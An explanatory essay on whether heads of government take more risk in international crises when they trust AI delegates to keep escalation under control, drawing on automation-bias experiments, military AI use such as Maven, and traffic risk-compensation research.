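# Do leaders take greater risks in crises when they trust AI systems to keep events under control?

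## What is the concern about leaders who trust AI to contain a crisis?

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, find targets and suggest plans, and some writers on strategy expect it to shape how heads of government handle international crises. A leader who believes that an AI system can keep any confrontation from getting out of hand may enter confrontations that he or she would have avoided with only human staff to rely on. Even if the system made each crisis safer, war could then become more likely overall because there would be more crises. This concern applies even when the system works as the leader intends, and it is less familiar than the fear of machines that disobey or start a war by themselves, which accounts for much of the public worry. No study has observed a head of government using an AI system to manage a crisis, so the arguments for and against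 this concern rest on evidence from neighbouring fields, including psychology, military history and banking.

Suppose two states claim the same shoal. One has begun to build on it, and the prime minister of the other must decide whether to send three frigates to stop the work. The head of her navy tells her that he cannot guarantee what will happen once the ships are within sight of each other. A captain may panic, or the other government may decide that it cannot back down. She keeps the frigates in port and sends a protest. Now suppose she has an AI system that monitors every sensor feed, drafts the messages to the other side and passes orders to the frigates. She sends the frigates because the system estimates a one in a hundred chance of anything worse than a collision and will turn the ships around if the incident threatens to grow.

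The prime minister here is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The system is her *AI delegate*, which advises, negotiates or acts for her. The example assumes a *faithful delegate*, one that pursues its principal's aims as instructed. A faithful delegate may still be incompetent, and even a very competent one doesn't control the rival's ships, so a frightened officer on the other side could still fire on three frigates as the delegate turns them around.

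*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, as when a collision leads to gunfire and the gunfire to air strikes on a port. *Escalation control* is the ability to escalate a conflict only as far as one chooses. The prime minister sends the frigates because she thinks the delegate has given her that ability.

### The argument in four links

Set out in full, the concern is a chain of four claims:

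1. The leader trusts the system to keep a crisis limited.
2. That trust exceeds the system's reliability.
3. Because of the trust, the leader takes more risk.
4. The added risk outweighs the safety that the system provides.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. A leader who ignores the system won't become bolder because of it. A leader whose trust matches the system's reliability knows the risk she is taking. Her choice may be reckless, or unfair to the people who would suffer in a war, but she hasn't misjudged the system. If trust changes how a leader feels but not what she decides, it doesn't make the crisis more dangerous. And if the system removes more danger than the leader's boldness adds, everyone is safer with it, even though she overestimates it.

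Suppose a leader enters *n* confrontations in a decade and each has the same independent chance *p* of ending in war. The chance of at least one war is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* times *p* when that product is small. The figures below are invented.

| Case | Confrontations entered | True chance of war in each | Chance of at least one war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 2 | 2% | 4.0% |
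| AI delegate, leader slightly bolder, trust accurate | 3 | 1% | 3.0% |
| AI delegate, leader much bolder, trust accurate | 5 | 1% | 4.9% |
| AI delegate, leader much bolder, believes 1% | 5 | 1.5% | 7.3% |

If an AI system halves the danger of each confrontation, a leader can enter about twice as many before the total risk rises above its original level. She is safer than before with three confrontations, but not with five. Trust can therefore lead to more risk-taking, and even to more war, when the leader has judged the system correctly. Excessive trust makes things worse because she also underestimates the risk. In the last row, she thinks it is 4.9% when it is actually 7.3%.

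Research on risk compensation examines whether people take more risks when they feel safer. A similar idea in nuclear strategy, the "stability–instability paradox", holds that nuclear weapons deter all-out war between the states that own them and therefore make smaller conflicts between them more likely. This can happen even if nobody overestimates how well the weapons deter all-out war. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) applies the paradox to AI.

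### Too much trust and too little

The first two links concern trust in a machine, which has an established vocabulary. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses information and recommends actions, which a human may accept or reject. *Automation bias* means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms of it: errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they act on its bad guidance. The prime minister would commit an error of omission if she did nothing while the rival's submarines left port because her delegate had flagged nothing. She would commit an error of commission if she followed its advice to move closer even though her own officers' reports showed it was wrong.

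*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Kahn and colleagues add that a person without automation bias may have *calibrated trust*, which matches how reliable the system is, rather than algorithm aversion.

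Some evidence suggests that the second link may not weaken as systems improve, even though a very good system is hard to overrate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The likely reason is that people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. An AI system that had handled twenty minor incidents without a mistake would be better than one with a mixed record, but a leader might still watch it less closely during the twenty-first.

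*Overconfidence* is being more certain of one's own judgement, abilities or prospects than the facts support. It differs from automation bias, which concerns a machine, and a leader can have either one without the other. For example, a general may distrust computers and still be too sure of winning a war quickly.

### Three different mistakes

Discussion of AI and war tends to run together three errors that a leader in the prime minister's position might make.

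The leader might accept a wrong recommendation. Suppose the delegate reports that the rival's main fleet is far away when it is close by, and she acts on the report. This is ordinary automation bias, and it has ordinary remedies, such as consulting a second source or assigning an officer to check the delegate's reports.

A leader who has better AI than her rival, or thinks she does, might overrate her chance of winning a fight, even if the AI has given her no bad advice. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary on the site AI Frontiers, describes a hypothetical leader who believes that the country's military AI is 85% better than the enemy's and who "might feel invincible".

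Or she might overestimate her ability to stop. She may judge her chances of winning accurately, and the delegate may have been right about every fact so far, but she sends the frigates because she is sure she can call the whole thing off at any moment. This error is central to the concern and is the hardest to catch by checking the delegate's work, because the mistake is in what she expects the other side to do.

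The difference affects what counts as evidence. An experiment in which officers accept a false target identification measures whether they accept wrong recommendations, but it is weak evidence about whether a head of government would start a confrontation believing she could end it. Records of governments that expected easy victories are more relevant but still ambiguous, because a leader who expects to win quickly also expects the fighting to stop soon, and the documents may not show which belief led her to take the risk.

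### What the systems do in 2026

The systems armed forces have now are much more modest than the prime minister's delegate. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US Defense Department. Maven combines sensor data, intelligence and other military data, uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets, and delivers the results to commanders, who decide. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven before 2026 to match, with twenty people, a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand.

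Use of Maven is spreading quickly. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting. Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed a contract for it in November.

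These uses help a commander decide what to strike and how to keep a force supplied, but not whether to enter a confrontation or how to get out of one. At the conference that Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven's speed and also noted that the department had underestimated how long past wars would last. Faster targeting does not correct such underestimates. The four-link argument is therefore partly a forecast, because it requires either systems that can do more than Maven or leaders who mistake the ability to strike quickly for control over what follows.

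Diplomacy has so far dealt with a different danger, that a machine might make the decision itself. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans need to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both also stressed prudence in developing military AI, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had not made such a statement before, in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The readout contains nothing about AI advice to leaders, or about AI in crises short of nuclear use.

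A later understanding between President Donald Trump and Xi goes further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two had agreed in Shenzhen that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. The prime minister in the example would comply with both statements, since she herself gave the order to sail.

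In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, makes much the same complaint. He welcomes the Biden–Xi statement but notes that it is nonbinding, and he thinks it overshadows the harder problem that AI may create "false confidence" in the information that shapes leaders' decisions. He also notes that a draft of a US-led declaration on military AI called for human control over actions critical to "informing" nuclear decisions as well as executing them, but the published version omitted that passage.

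### Who expects the problem, and who doubts it

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, has raised this concern in several works. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, begins with two biases that he finds in leaders generally. An "illusion of control" makes them overconfident that they can manage events, and they overestimate how centralised and disciplined their adversaries are. The second bias matters for stopping a crisis, because a rival government with a loose grip on its own forces may be unable to halt even when it wants to. People may also defer to AI because they think its output rests on hard science, because it works at a speed and complexity beyond them, or because they fear that it will outsmart them.

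*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, similarly argues that decision-support systems may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force and by creating "illusions of certainty". However, according to a summary of Johnson's *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), flexible, probability-minded leaders and rigid, doctrinaire ones would handle the same machine advice differently, with some trusting it and others questioning or overriding it.

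Johnson acknowledges that his 2023 argument is mostly deductive, because evidence on nuclear escalation is so scarce. The argument also combines the illusion of control, which is a belief about oneself, with deference, which is a belief about a machine. A leader who defers might as easily follow the machine's advice to stay out. To conclude that these two tendencies make a leader bolder, one must also assume that she treats the machine's supposed powers as her own. That assumption is plausible, and the prime minister does this, but Johnson's general evidence about bias does not establish it.

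The main reply to this concern is that leaders would not defer to AI. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that political leaders are far too confident in their own judgement to let a machine make a nuclear decision, or to follow its advice blindly when they disagree. It argues that elected leaders would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. On this account, Biden and Xi found it easy to agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither would ever have considered the alternative.

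This is a persuasive answer to the fear that leaders will obey machines. It is a much weaker answer to the four-link argument, which doesn't require anyone to obey a machine. The prime minister already wanted to stop the building work, and the delegate told her that she could do so safely. A confident leader has every reason to welcome such advice, and the commentary itself acknowledges that AI can contribute to miscalculation by "overly confident humans".

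The reply contains a better objection than its main one. If leaders already believe they can master any crisis, an AI delegate would add little to their confidence, and the wars they blunder into would have happened anyway. The effect would then fall mainly on cautious leaders, whom an admiral's doubts had been enough to restrain.

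## Do people take more risk when they feel protected?

The third link of the argument is that people take more risk when they feel safe. Researchers have tested it mainly on roads, where millions of people make similar choices every day and governments count the deaths. When people respond to protection by taking more risk, this *risk compensation* offsets some or all of the protection. Most traffic researchers accept that drivers compensate for some safety measures, but they disagree about how much of the protection is lost.

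### Peltzman's trade and Wilde's target

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman offered a theory of how drivers would respond, which Vrolix (2006) describes in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. The theory treats safety as one of several goods a driver wants. Another is "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. Driving more intensely raises the driver's chance of death, but a padded panel makes a crash at any given speed less likely to kill. The theory therefore predicts that people will drive more intensely in safer cars, just as they usually buy more of a thing when its price falls.

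Suppose, with invented figures, that a man drives at 60 miles an hour and has a yearly risk of death of 10 in 100,000. A new car would cut this to 6 if he drove as before. But he would rather give up some of that extra safety to save time, so he speeds up to 66, which brings his risk to 8. He is safer than he was, though less safe than the engineers expected, and he gets to work sooner. With different preferences he might have ended up at 6 or 11, and Peltzman's theory doesn't predict which. David Henderson, an economist who heard Peltzman first present the work, stresses on Econlib that the theory doesn't require drivers to offset the whole safety gain. He also points out that the time saved is a benefit too.

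The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, called *risk homeostasis*. He argued that each person has a target level of risk, compares it with the risk they perceive, and acts to close the gap, much as a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. In Wilde's theory, the driver would speed up until his risk was back at 10 in 100,000. A country's long-run accident rate would depend only on how many accidents its people will tolerate. Better roads and cars would not lower that rate for long unless something also lowered the target level of risk, such as a reward for drivers who haven't crashed.

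So Peltzman's theory allows an offset of any size, while Wilde's predicts a more or less complete one. If Peltzman is right, whether a good AI delegate makes war less likely depends on how badly leaders want what a confrontation can win them. If Wilde is right, even a very good delegate can't make war less likely for long unless leaders come to want less risk. Some writing on AI assumes Wilde's version. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a critique of how AI developers treat safety, asserts that operators use safety technology to "equalize their risk tolerance".

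Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply at first because drivers were taking unusual care, and accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. This fits Wilde's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the switch really was dangerous until drivers got used to it, and they relaxed as the danger passed. Critics add that Wilde never explained how to measure a person's target level of risk, which makes his theory hard to refute.

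### How large an offset can be

Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, offers a simple way to compare cases in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991):

actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers would predict if nobody behaved differently. The feedback factor *f* measures how people respond. It is zero if they don't respond, between −1 and 0 if they use up part of the added safety, −1 if they use up all of it, and below −1 if they end up less safe than before. It can also be positive, since some measures make people more careful.

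Drivers offset little, if any, of the protection from compulsory seat belts. If engineers expect a belt law to cut drivers' deaths by 10% and *f* is zero, deaths fall by 10%. Evans puts *f* for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2, so deaths would fall by between 9% and 12%.

He illustrates a partial offset with an experiment that he and a colleague ran on closed roads. Drivers waited at a crossroads and chose the last moment they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. A car that accelerated harder would have given them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They kept only 0.13 of the 0.50 seconds, so *f* was −0.74.

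Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. With the brakes, some kinds of crash became rarer and others more common, but the total did not change, so the offset was roughly full. If engineers had expected 10% fewer crashes, then 0 = (1 + *f*) × 10%, and *f* was −1. However, the crashes that the brakes seemed to encourage were milder than those they prevented, so *f* was between −1 and 0 when measured by harm instead of by the number of crashes.

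Painted pedestrian crossings show the clearest net loss in safety. Over five years, cars hit 177 people at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but after adjusting for that, pedestrians were still about twice as likely to be hit there. If planners had expected the paint to cut collisions by 20%, a doubling would be a safety change of −100%, and *f* would be −6. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel secure, although approaching drivers did nothing to make them safer. Of the road examples, this is the most similar to the prime minister's mistake, because the pedestrians' safety depended on someone else stopping.

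The factor *f* can also be applied to the invented figures for her confrontations over the shoal. With human staff, she entered two confrontations, which carried a total risk of war of 4.0%. If a delegate halves the risk in each confrontation, its expected effect is a 50% reduction in risk, and *f* depends on how many confrontations she then enters.

| Confrontations entered with the delegate | Chance of at least one war | Change from 4.0% | *f* |
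|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | Half the risk | 0 |
| 3 | 3.0% | A quarter less | About −0.5 |
| 4 | 3.9% | Almost none | About −1 |
| 5 | 4.9% | Nearly a quarter more | About −1.5 |

### What happened with belts and helmets

Peltzman tested his theory on American accident data from 1947 to 1972. He used the years before the safety rules to project how many people would have died without them, and compared this with the number who did. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident result, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, and accidents that damaged only property increased. Although the total effect was zero, this doesn't match Wilde's theory, which predicts that drivers would end up at the same risk as before. Peltzman found that drivers were safer and other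 people were in more danger.

Critics soon attacked Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for trends over time and found them unstable. It also found that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily, and that his comparisons between places conflicted with his comparisons between years. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several researchers who, contrary to Peltzman, had found that seat belts and the federal standards substantially reduced deaths inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham, whose 1984 work Vrolix summarises, extended the data to 1981. They found some added deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few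 to cancel out the lives saved in cars.

Pedestrian and cyclist deaths help researchers test whether seat belts harm third parties. A belt can't protect people outside the car, so any effect on their deaths must come through the way people drive. Britain made belts compulsory in January 1983. Harvey and Durbin, who analysed the monthly figures at Parliament's request, found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They were cautious about blaming the law. When one country changes its law on one date, researchers can't separate the law's effect from the effects of whatever else changed at the time.

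American states passed their seat belt laws in different years, which allows a better test. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data on belt use and road deaths in every state from 1983 to 1997. They compared each state with itself over time and looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Belts clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A simpler comparison had seemed to support Peltzman, because more people outside cars died where belt use was higher. But people are also more likely to wear belts where the roads are dangerous, which would produce the same pattern even if belts had no effect on driving.

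A result that is not statistically significant doesn't rule out a small effect. In one of Cohen and Einav's main estimates, the 95% margin of error includes a rise of up to about 0.2% in deaths outside cars for each 1% rise in belt use. Roughly 5,000 people outside cars and 35,000 inside them died each year, so even that rise would have offset only about a fifth of the lives that belts saved. In one version of the analysis, deaths outside cars did rise in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and Cohen and Einav could not explain why.

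Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the study and extended it to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022). The stricter laws, which let police stop drivers solely for not wearing a seatbelt, cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Most estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars, but a few showed an increase, mainly when populous states were given more weight. The laws may therefore have caused some harm to third parties, but the effect is small enough that detecting it depends on the method used.

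Research on bicycle helmets has similar findings. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen didn't support risk compensation, three were mixed, and two supported it, both from the same British laboratory. In ten studies, helmeted cyclists behaved more safely, although this may only mean that careful people wear helmets. Only three studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one, people who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while people who weren't used to helmets rode no differently. The reviewers don't count this as support for risk compensation, because slowing down without a helmet isn't the same as speeding up with one. That seems a little strict, because if Peltzman is right, someone who loses a familiar protection should take more care. A leader who had relied on an AI delegate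 for years might also take more care when it failed.

One of the two supportive studies, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), tested people on a task in which a helmet offered no protection. The researchers told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon. If this result holds up, a sense of safety can affect decisions that have nothing to do with the protection. It would be unwise to rely on it heavily, because few of the other helmet studies found such an effect.

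Outside traffic, the results are similar. *Does receiving a SARS-CoV-2 antibody test result change COVID-19 protective behaviors?* reports a randomised trial in which students who learned their results immediately took no more risks than students who learned them later. It also notes that exhaustive reviews of five protective measures, from seat belts to HIV-prevention drugs, found little evidence that people compensate for protection by taking more risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found some compensation but concluded that it was partial at best.

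The literature as a whole suggests that extra risk-taking usually offsets little or only part of a protective measure's benefit, so most measures still leave people safer. Wilde's claim that the offset is complete has very little support as a general rule. In some exceptional cases, such as the Munich taxis and the painted crossings, people did offset the whole benefit or end up less safe.

These findings are less reassuring about AI delegates than the number of studies might suggest, because belts and helmets help only once a crash has happened. Several researchers in Vrolix's review found that people compensate more for devices that help them avoid a crash, such as anti-lock brakes, than for devices that limit injury, such as airbags. They think this is because drivers can feel better brakes working every day but never feel the airbag. An AI delegate meant to stop a crisis short of war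 is much more like the brakes.

Motor racing shows that a strong motive can lead people to take more risk even when a safety device only limits injury. According to a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison that Henderson recounts, compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, while accidents per race increased. The drivers were still safer overall, because the restraints protected them in the extra crashes too. A delegate that only lowers the chance of war does not limit the harm once a war has begun.

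Most of the risk would also fall on people other than the leader. A driver who speeds up because of a seat belt saves time but puts pedestrians in more danger. In the prime minister's case, the people in danger would be the sailors on her frigates and those who live near the ports on both coasts. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* describes a similar problem in medicine. Trials found little or no risk compensation among circumcised men, who are less likely to catch HIV. But mathematical models showed that if couples stopped using condoms, women who wrongly assumed that their circumcised partners were uninfected could face more danger, even while infections fell in the population as a whole.

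### Would a head of government compensate?

In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund proposed four conditions that make people more likely to respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. They have to notice the measure, it has to affect them, they need a motive to change their behavior, and they must be free to do so. All four conditions, which Vrolix sets out, can be applied to a leader who delegates to an AI system.

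A motorist won't drive less carefully because of a steel beam in the car door if he doesn't know it's there. Similarly, software that improves the navy's sorting of radar data wouldn't embolden a prime minister who didn't know about it. But an AI delegate that briefs her in person is about as noticeable as a protective measure can be, and its manufacturer and her defence ministry would probably make sure she heard about its successes.

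Whether the delegate's estimate affects a leader depends on what she believed before. The prime minister felt safer because the estimate replaced an admiral's doubts. By Hedlund's reasoning, a leader who had no doubts to begin with would not compensate by taking more risk. This agrees with the earlier objection that the effect would occur mainly in cautious leaders.

Governments differ more than drivers do in whether they have a motive to take risks. Nearly all drivers would like to arrive sooner, but a government that is content with its borders has little to gain from a confrontation, however safe it seems, and may use a delegate only to stay out of trouble. The prime minister, by contrast, wants construction on the shoal to stop. She may also face an election and a rival she would enjoy humiliating.

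Hedlund observed that drivers have plenty of freedom because the police enforce most traffic laws loosely. A head of government may need a vote in parliament to start a war, but can often move a few ships on her own authority. If leaders do take more risk when they feel protected, it would probably show first in small moves that need nobody's consent, such as patrols, close overflights and ultimatums, which can also start a crisis.

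So a leader like the prime minister would meet all four conditions, and other leaders would fail at least one. Compensation is therefore plausible for some leaders, but we can't infer the size of *f* from this, and the comparison with drivers fails in several ways.

Crises are so rare that even a large effect on leaders' risk-taking could go unnoticed for decades. Traffic researchers can estimate *f* because tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year. But a prime minister may face only two or three serious confrontations in office, and there are fewer than two hundred heads of government to study.

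Because crises are rare, a leader also gets little feedback on how well her AI system handles them, which could make her either less or more likely to take risks. If drivers take more risks with better brakes because they feel them working, a leader who has never seen the system handle a real crisis may not trust it enough to become bolder. But a driver who overrates his brakes finds out on the first wet road and slows down, while a leader who overrates her AI system may get no warning before the crisis in which it fails. The twenty minor incidents it handled well give her some feedback, but only on how it performs when the other side doesn't much want to fight.

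The largest difference between driving and a crisis is that a crisis involves a rival who can respond. A wet road doesn't become more slippery because a driver has bought better tyres, but another government can see the frigates coming and react. It may back down because it thinks she can control events, in which case her boldness succeeds and she is likely to repeat it. Or it may send four frigates of its own, perhaps because it has a delegate too. Either response changes the danger that her delegate was supposed to reduce, so the delegate's expected effect is no longer a fixed number that *f* can multiply. Working out the result requires a model of the crisis that includes both sides, which the traffic evidence can't supply. Nor can that evidence show whether people treat advice from a machine as protection, which experiments with AI help and drones test more directly.

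## Does having AI or remote weapons make people bolder?

A delegate could make the prime minister bolder in three ways. She might become more confident that an estimate is right, such as the one in a hundred chance of anything worse than a collision. She might become more willing to accept a risk whose size she already knows. Or she might become readier to send the frigates. These changes are distinct, so a study of one is only indirect evidence about the others. For example, a leader can be certain that her delegate's estimate is right and still keep her ships in port because the estimate is alarming.

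### Confidence in an answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and some participants could also get advice from an AI model. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong, because with a reliable model it would be hard to tell excessive trust from sensible use of good advice.

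In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 3%. The extra answers were mostly wrong. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. The AI must therefore have done more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. It must also have led some people to wrong answers when they would have found the right ones without it.

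Another of the experiments also measured confidence and tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
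| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

Without AI or money, people's average confidence was close to the small share of questions they got right. With AI, their confidence was more than seven times their accuracy.

Financial incentives helped a little. With them, people who had access to the AI consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without them, and got more answers right. But they were almost as confident and still hardly ever declined to answer. Answering so often cost them money, because the payment rule made each answer an even bet, worth taking only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. Based on the figures in the table, a typical participant with the AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for one without it.

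In a later experiment the researchers displayed the payment rule beside every question. People with the AI then declined 8% of the questions, up from 2% with no money at stake, but people without it declined 41% under the same rule. The gap was about as wide when the advice appeared unrequested. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people can still use their own judgement when they have a reason to. A head of government has a much stronger reason than ten cents. However, a strong incentive helps only if she has some judgement of her own to use, and she may know very little about what a rival's captains will do.

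In the shoal example, the prime minister kept the frigates in port because the admiral effectively told her "I don't know". If officers with AI advice become as reluctant to say that as these participants were, a leader could lose one restraint on her decisions, even if she never consults the AI herself.

People might treat a more accurate AI differently from one that is nearly always wrong, though. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used one that was right about half the time. They gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let some participants consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, they secretly set the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation either way.

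In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, with 359 participants, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it accepted its wrong answers about four times in five. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning about the problem. People who trusted AI more were more likely to do this.

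With good and bad advice combined, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, to roughly 51%, but raised confidence by nearly 12 points, from 65% to 77%. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were wrong. A leader relying on an AI system that has never been used in a real crisis would also lack feedback on its mistakes.

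Time pressure didn't make people more likely to accept bad advice. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. These participants solved fewer puzzles, with or without the chatbot, but those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people with no time limit. In a third experiment, paying participants for right answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced cognitive surrender but didn't eliminate it.

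These results measure confidence in an answer. They provide good support for the second link of the argument, that trust can exceed a system's reliability, at least among ordinary people answering questions with little at stake. They provide much less support for the third link, because nobody is put in danger by a wrong answer about a turtle's colour in a cartoon.

### Appetite for a gamble

The Columbia Card Task measures how much risk people will accept. A player turns over cards one at a time from a face-down deck. Most cards add 10 or 30 points, but one or three, depending on the round, are loss cards that subtract 250 or 750 points and end the round. The player can stop at any time and keep the points won so far, so turning over more cards means accepting more risk.

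*The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023) used this task to test whether people take more risk when they think a machine is enhancing their abilities. In its altered version of the game, each round began with the cards face up for a second, followed by a very fast shuffle. Participants wore electrode caps, and the researchers told them that an AI was reading their brain activity and adjusting inaudible sounds to help them follow the cards. In fact there were no sounds, and nobody could have followed the shuffle. Each person played 20 rounds with the system supposedly on and 20 with it supposedly off.

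Most participants believed the story. On average, they expected to score 480 points with the system on and 347 with it off. But believing it was on didn't clearly change how many cards they turned over. The average effect was 0.08 (plausible range −0.04 to 0.20), on a scale where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The people who expected the most help did take more risk when they thought they were getting it, with an effect of 0.15 (plausible range 0.02 to 0.26).

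Aalto University's press release, *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking*, states the result more strongly than the paper does. According to the release, most participants thought the system had helped them, and this made them take greater risks. The paper supports only the claim that greater risk-taking was associated with high expectations. Even that claim is shaky, because the analysis covered only 27 people and the researchers didn't control who had high expectations. People who expect a lot from a technology may differ from others in ways that also affect how they gamble.

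Still, the pattern is roughly what the four-link argument predicts. The bolder participants may only have thought that the danger was smaller, without acquiring a greater taste for it. Someone who really could track the loss cards would be right to turn over more of the others. The card task can't separate these two explanations. The prime minister would send her frigates in either case, but the remedy depends on which explanation is right. Accurate information about the delegate would correct a mistaken estimate of danger but wouldn't change a taste for it.

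The electrodes recorded a weaker brain response to loss cards when participants thought the system was on. Villa and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt these losses had less to do with them.

A working chatbot had a clearer effect in Bagnari de Seabra (2024), in *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, a master's dissertation in psychology. It used the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task, in which a player decides how many of 64 face-down cards to collect. Each card is worth 20 cents, but one card hides a bomb, and a player who collects it loses everything from that round. With *k* cards, the chance of losing everything is *k*/64 and the average winnings are

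0.20 × *k* × (64 − *k*)/64 euros.

Average winnings are highest at 32 cards, at €3.20, so someone who cares only about average winnings will pick 32. Picking fewer shows risk aversion, and picking more shows a liking for risk.

The final analysis covered 138 people, randomly assigned to play two rounds with or without a chatbot. In the first round, the two groups chose similar numbers of cards, averaging 28.0 with the chatbot and 26.2 without it. In the second round, the averages were 28.4 and 23.4, which gave the chatbot users a 44% chance of losing everything and the others a 37% chance. The chatbot users' average winnings rose from about €2.97 to €3.16.

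The chatbot reduced caution more than it increased recklessness. Bagnari de Seabra had instructed it to ask people about their attitude to risk and then give advice based on expected utility theory, under which a risk-neutral player should choose 32 cards. In the second round, 25% of chatbot users chose exactly 32, compared with 5% of the others, and 26% chose more than 32, compared with 17%. A chatbot with different instructions might have made people more cautious.

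The gap between the groups opened mainly because people without the chatbot became more cautious, especially those who had hit the bomb in the first round. Chatbot users stayed willing to take risks, and in this game they were right to, because the cards are reshuffled each round and players learn nothing about the next round from a loss. Leaders in an international crisis, however, can learn from a bad outcome. If a collision at the shoal nearly leads to gunfire, the prime minister has learned something about the rival's captains and about her delegate, and she should probably be more careful next time. An adviser that steadies people after a bad experience could do harm if it also keeps them from learning from that experience.

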